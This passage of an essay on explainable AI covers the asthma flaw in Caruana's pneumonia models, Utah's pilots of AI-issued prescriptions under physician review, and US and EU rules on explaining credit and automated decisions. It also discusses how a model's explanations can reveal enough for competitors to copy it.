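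A test on held-out patients could not reveal the problem, because those patients had received the same care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that a model scores better on such a test if it predicts the pattern. The model would suit a health insurer, which needs to know what happens to patients under normal care, but it needs repair before a hospital uses it to choose treatments.

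The team assumed that the neural network had learned the asthma pattern, since the rules and the logistic regression both had, but nobody showed that it had. They knew ways to fix this problem, such as retraining the network without asthmatic patients. They rejected the network because it might have learned other dangerous patterns that they could not see. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care that made pregnancy look protective.

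Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset with a GAM that included ten pairwise terms, the design behind the EBM. They trained it on 9,847 patients and tested it on 4,352 others. They also used the method to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving, with 100,823 patients in the test set. The AUCs were:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
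|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GAM with pairwise terms | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The GAM, the readable model, was the most accurate on pneumonia and almost tied for first on hospital readmission. The table doesn't include a neural network, but the GAM beat logistic regression by 0.014, which is much of the 0.02 lead the neural network had in the 1990s. If the GAM had existed then, the team could have insisted on a readable model and lost little accuracy on this dataset.

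Asthma also lowered the predicted risk in the new model, but this time a doctor could correct it. If the asthma term subtracts 0.3 from the log-odds, a patient whose risk would otherwise be 10% appears to have a risk of 7.6%. Deleting the term restores the 10%, and changing it to +0.3 gives 13%. The doctor has to use medical knowledge to choose between these figures, because the data include too few asthmatic patients who went without intensive care to show which is right. Either change would probably lower the model's AUC on the old records, even though it makes the model safer.

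The other curves showed more problems. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause. The heart rate curve was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. No patient had a recorded rate in that range, apparently because staff had entered normal rates as zero.

The hospital readmission model is harder to read because it has more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues instead showed the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients. A doctor can check six terms, but could miss a pattern like the asthma one if it is among the thousands of terms that rarely rank in a patient's top six.

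The pneumonia case shows that a dangerous pattern can pass an accuracy test and that a person reading a model can find it, but a single case can't show how often either happens. Most of the data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues observed missed such patterns. The network never reached a clinical trial, so nobody knows how many patients it would have harmed or how many its greater accuracy would have saved.

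### Testing in place of explanation

Some critics argue that medical AI needs proof that it works, not an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still do not fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors and researchers. Surgeons long removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would prevent the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers also expected high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but in a trial, those who took them had higher rates of cancer and death.

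On this view, preferring readable models can lead to more deaths. If a black box detects 95% of strokes and a readable model detects 90%, a hospital that chooses the readable one misses 50 more of every 1,000 strokes. The doctors who would otherwise make the diagnosis can't always explain their judgements either.

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) adds that existing methods are poorly suited to justifying single decisions. A doctor often cannot tell whether the explanation of one patient's result makes sense, and falls back on intuition. According to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk by Ghassemi, Ghassemi does see a use for explanations in auditing and monitoring a system for flaws and biases. The experiments on reliance support the paper's caution, since on average explanations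 did not help people and AI make better decisions together.

How far testing can replace explanation depends on the test. A test of accuracy on old records would have favoured the pneumonia network. A trial in which hospitals sent patients home on the network's advice could have exposed the fault, but perhaps only after asthmatic patients had died. Aspirin has been shown to work in the patients who take it, whereas a score on past records measures predictions that nobody acted on.

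Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that medical AI needs both trials and explanations. Explanations cannot replace trials, but trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from the patients whom doctors later treat. If an explanation shows that a model is medically implausible, its developers can discard it before a trial starts. Cinà and colleagues also question the comparison of AI systems with drugs, suggesting that an AI system may be more like a radiography machine. Only specialists may operate these machines, because users need to know enough about how they work to prevent certain failures.

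They also argue that Ghassemi's objection applies mainly to images. When software highlights a kidney on a scan, a doctor cannot tell whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. In a health record, each input has a clear meaning, so a doctor who sees that a prediction is based on glucose and body mass index can judge whether that is sensible. The distinction is reasonable, but the asthma rule also used a clear input, and doctors needed their knowledge of hospital practice to see why it was dangerous.

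Another reply to the critics is that a model's average reliability gives an individual patient nothing to contest. An asthmatic patient whom the hospital sends home learns little from hearing that the model is right 95% of the time. But if the hospital says that asthma lowered the estimated risk, the patient or a doctor can object that asthmatic patients did well only because they received intensive care. Bjerring and Busch argue more broadly in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that if AI becomes more accurate than doctors, doctors will be obliged to follow it but unable to discuss its reasons with patients who have to choose a treatment.

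Patients may still prefer accuracy to explanations, as the English citizens' juries did for strokes and kidney transplants. Patients and doctors most need reasons when they know something relevant that is missing from the model's input. A patient can also contest a result without seeing the reasons for it, by asking a doctor to examine the case afresh.

### Prescriptions by AI in Utah

Utah is trying out a system that relies on review by physicians. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported in October that the state had authorised Nolla Health to let its AI prescribe acne treatments, from $4.99 a month. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. The AI can choose only from treatment plans approved in advance. It prescribes creams and other topical treatments but no pills, and it does not handle severe acne.

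The company's plan loosens the review in stages, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026):

| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician checks every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
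| 3 | Later patients | A physician checks a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | – |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the schedule differently, with one physician in the first stage, daily checks in the second and weekly samples in the third. In both accounts, physicians first approve prescriptions, then check them all afterwards, and finally check only some. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

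To move to the next stage, the AI must agree with physicians in 95% of cases and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. These conditions are sensible, but meeting them in a small sample is limited evidence. If 100 patients have no serious adverse events, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. With 500 patients, the limit falls to about 0.6%. Similarly, if the AI agrees with physicians in 95 of 100 cases, its long-run agreement rate could still be about 89%.

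Agreement with a physician also doesn't prove that a prescription is right. A physician who reviews a prescription the AI has already written may accept an error they would not have made alone, as people did in the experiment on meals and carbohydrates. Having physicians write their own prescriptions first would be a stricter test. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases, but that figure may also include accepted errors if the clinicians saw the recommendations first.

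In the third stage, physicians could miss rare errors. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten are wrong. A random 10% sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten. The rule that a physician examines every side effect helps catch errors that patients notice, but not a treatment that fails to work.

The conditions don't depend on anyone understanding how the AI chooses a treatment. Patients can challenge a prescription by messaging a physician at any time, and they keep their right to sue. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), made with Nolla, bars the company from using its terms of service to limit its liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause, and states that the agreement is not an endorsement. However, a state can waive only its own rules, and Sara Gerke, a law professor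 interviewed by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the system is a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration.

Utah had already met resistance over an earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Physicians were to review its output for the first 250 patients, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked officials to suspend the pilot. The officials refused, saying that physicians were still approving every renewal. Their reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), adds that patients and pharmacists can always ask for a physician's review, and invites the board to examine how often the AI and physicians agree.

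According to a note from the law firm Hooper Lundy, the incidents in the Doctronic pilot carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk to patients. That rating comes from comparisons the company submitted, in a phase when physicians could stop a bad renewal. It is therefore weak evidence of how safe the system would be with less review.

The Utah pilots show that a regulator can permit an AI to act without requiring an explanation of each decision, provided that the task is narrow and people check the results. Neither pilot compares a version that gives explanations with one that does not, so the pilots do not show that explanations are unnecessary. The approach also suits acne better than pneumonia, because a patient can usually see whether a cream is working and stop using it, but a hospital that wrongly sends a pneumonia patient home may not be able to correct the mistake.

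### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, an applicant who is refused a loan has a right to know the reasons, however accurate the lender's model is. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the details. A lender must normally tell the applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give the reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them.

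A lender's reasons for denying credit must be specific and must be the main ones. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards. The official commentary on Regulation B says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, which amounts to a legal requirement of faithfulness. It also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

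For credit scores, the commentary describes two acceptable ways of choosing the reasons. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for those who only just passed. Other methods are acceptable if they give similar results.

The choice of comparison group can change the order of the reasons. In the bank's original logistic regression, the applicant with two missed payments and a short history is compared with the average applicant. Missed payments add 0.68 to the log-odds and short history adds 0.28, so missed payments come first. If the comparison were instead with applicants who only just passed, and they had 1.3 missed payments on average and 10% of them had short histories, missed payments would add 0.45 × (2 − 1.3) = 0.32 and short history would add 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.36, so short history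 would come first. This applicant would learn of both reasons in either case, but if the model had 30 inputs and the bank gave only four reasons, the comparison group could determine which ones the applicant learns.

A lawful notice under Regulation B might not tell applicants how to get approved. It could list late payments and a short credit history without mentioning that a longer history alone would have been enough. The regulation therefore requires something closer to a short feature attribution than to a counterfactual explanation.

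In a May 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, applied these rules to complex algorithms, saying that lenders may not use one if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. The bureau did not ban post-hoc explanations, but it warned that they are approximations and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) quotes Rohit Chopra, then the bureau's director, as saying that applicants keep their right to a specific explanation even when a company does not understand its own algorithm. In a second circular, in September 2023, the bureau added that lenders cannot simply tick the nearest reason on its sample form if it does not reflect the real one.

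Guidance of this kind can change with the bureau's leadership, and in May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so lenders would still have to meet it without the two circulars, but they would have less detailed advice on how to do so with a complex model.

### European law on automated decisions

In the European Union, the right to an explanation comes mainly from data protection law and covers much more than credit. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the law allows such decisions, the person can usually demand human review and contest the outcome. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

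In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A bank therefore cannot avoid the EU's rules on automated decisions just by having an officer sign off on every score. The rules may not apply if the officer really weighs the case and the score plays a smaller part.

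Lawyers disputed for years whether "meaningful information" included an explanation of a particular decision. The Court answered on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated them a poor credit risk. The customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result, but it refused to say much, citing trade secrets.

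The Court ruled that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a company cannot meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation in detail. Publishing all the weights of a neural network would therefore not meet the duty, although it would be a completely faithful explanation in Suzuki and Wang's sense.

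The Court suggested that a company could tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different, which is a counterfactual explanation. A counterfactual about missed payments would help the refused loan applicant check whether the bank had recorded the right number of them. It is less clear whether one counterfactual is enough to explain the "principles" behind a complicated model.

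The Court held that a company does not have to reveal its whole algorithm, but cannot refuse to explain simply because an explanation might expose a trade secret. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if the explanation would reveal other people's data. National law cannot give trade secrets automatic priority.

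The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness and selecting job candidates. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it properly. Developers must supply instructions, intended for the bank or employer rather than the applicant, that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where relevant, how it can help explain its output.

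Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to a clear explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a system listed in Annex III and the decision seriously affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also applies when a person makes the final decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. It also excludes most AI in medical devices, because the Act classes those systems as high-risk under its product safety rules, not under Annex III.

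| Rule | Who must explain | Who gets the explanation | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (US) | Lender | Refused applicant | Specific main reasons |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Organisation that makes the automated decision | Person it concerns | The procedure and principles actually applied |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Developer | Organisation that uses the system | What it needs to interpret and use the output |
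| AI Act, Article 86 | Organisation that uses the system | Person affected | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision |

Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act were both due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and under the amended timetable Article 13 applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect, because it is outside the delayed chapter but depends on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system. A refused applicant may therefore be unable to use Article 86 before December 2027, and until then the GDPR is the safer basis for requesting an explanation.

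### What explanations give away

Companies may keep a model secret to prevent copying as well as embarrassment. A competitor can copy a model by submitting invented applicants and recording the results, a method called model extraction. Simple models are especially easy to copy. The bank's logistic regression has three inputs and a starting point, so four well-chosen applicants are enough to copy it if the bank reveals exact risks. An applicant with no missed payments, a long history and no steady income has a risk of 12%, or −2.0 in log-odds. One missed payment raises the risk to 17.5%, or −1.55, so its weight must be 0.45. Two more applicants give the other weights.

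Explanations make a lender's model faster to copy because each one can describe many applicants. If a bank explains that it refuses everyone who earns less than $5,000, a competitor need not test anyone below that income. Zhong and colleagues warn that lenders may therefore keep using black boxes and unfaithful explanations, even when a readable model would serve applicants better.

Their remedy, which they call Faithful Defense, is a readable model that reveals as little of itself as possible. It works for models made of rules, where the lender refuses anyone who meets all the conditions of at least one rule. GAMs whose curves are made of flat steps, which Zhong and colleagues say are the commonest models for scoring financial risk, can also take this form. For each refusal, the method proceeds as follows:

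1. Find a rule that the applicant meets, such as an income below $5,000.
2. Add a few other facts that are true of the applicant, such as being 20 or younger.
3. Choose those facts so that the longer description fits as few past applicants as possible.
4. Give the longer description as the explanation.

If 200 past applicants earned less than $5,000 but only 15 of them were 20 or younger, adding the age condition to the explanation reduces the number of people it covers from 200 to 15. The bank still refuses everyone who fits the explanation. When a later applicant fits an explanation the bank has already given, the bank repeats it and so reveals nothing new.

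Zhong and colleagues tested the method on three credit datasets against attackers who could submit 2,000 applicants. On two datasets, the attackers' copies of the model were usually less accurate than when the bank gave the plain rule, but on the third the difference was less clear. In some cases, attackers learned hardly more from the explanations than they did without any. LIME's explanations, by contrast, were sometimes wrong. Read as rules, they implied refusing 19.8% of the FICO applicants whom the model would have approved.

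The method protects the bank but can mislead applicants. An applicant told that the bank refused them because they earn less than $5,000 and are 20 or younger may wait until they turn 21 and reapply, only to find that age made no difference. The explanation also seems hard to reconcile with Regulation B, which requires reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered. Zhong and colleagues reply that a bank could split its rule into one for younger and one for older applicants without changing any decision, so that the explanation would match a real rule. By that logic, almost any true fact about an applicant could become a reason. They do propose telling applicants that there may be other reasons, but this would not reveal that the age condition is irrelevant.

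Disclosure can also help people game a model. If applicants learn that a bank looks at their account balance on the day they apply, some will borrow money for that day. Their score improves, but they are no more likely to repay the loan. Other responses, such as paying bills on time, do make applicants more likely to repay, and the bank should welcome them. The risk of gaming is greatest when a model relies on facts that are easy to change and do not affect repayment. A bank could reduce this risk by choosing better inputs rather than keeping its current ones secret.

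Explanations can harm other people's privacy too. Cinà and colleagues note that an explanation may help an outsider work out whether a person's record was in the training data. For a hospital's model, that could reveal that the person had a certain disease. An explanation that shows three similar borrowers who defaulted could expose those borrowers more directly.

Most of these drawbacks come from explaining a model to anyone who asks, as often as they like, and none of them justifies complete secrecy. A bank can limit how many applications one person submits, give reasons only to real applicants, and show the full model to a regulator who must keep it confidential. The Court's procedure for trade secrets similarly lets a judge or regulator see more than the customer does.

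### Whether a lender must use a simpler model

The laws are less strict than Zhong and colleagues suggest. They write that explanations must be completely faithful to satisfy the law, and that high-stakes fields such as finance generally require readable models. But Regulation B requires accurate main reasons for a decision, not a full account of the model, and the GDPR ruling requires an explanation that an ordinary person can follow. Article 13 of the AI Act requires that the organisation using a system can interpret its output. None of these rules requires lenders to use or avoid a particular type of model.

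A bank may use boosted trees if it can derive specific and accurate reasons from them. Choosing the main reasons is the hard part, because attribution methods can disagree. The bank would have to test whether its method identifies the factors that caused its refusals, and keep testing as the model changes.

With an EBM, the bank can read the reasons from the terms that produced the score, though it still has to choose a comparison group and decide how to describe any pairwise terms. This makes a readable model the easier way to comply, particularly for a small lender that can't afford to validate explanations. A bank whose black box predicts defaults much better can still choose to do that validation. If it can't confirm that its stated reasons are accurate, it has to find a better explanation method or use a different model.
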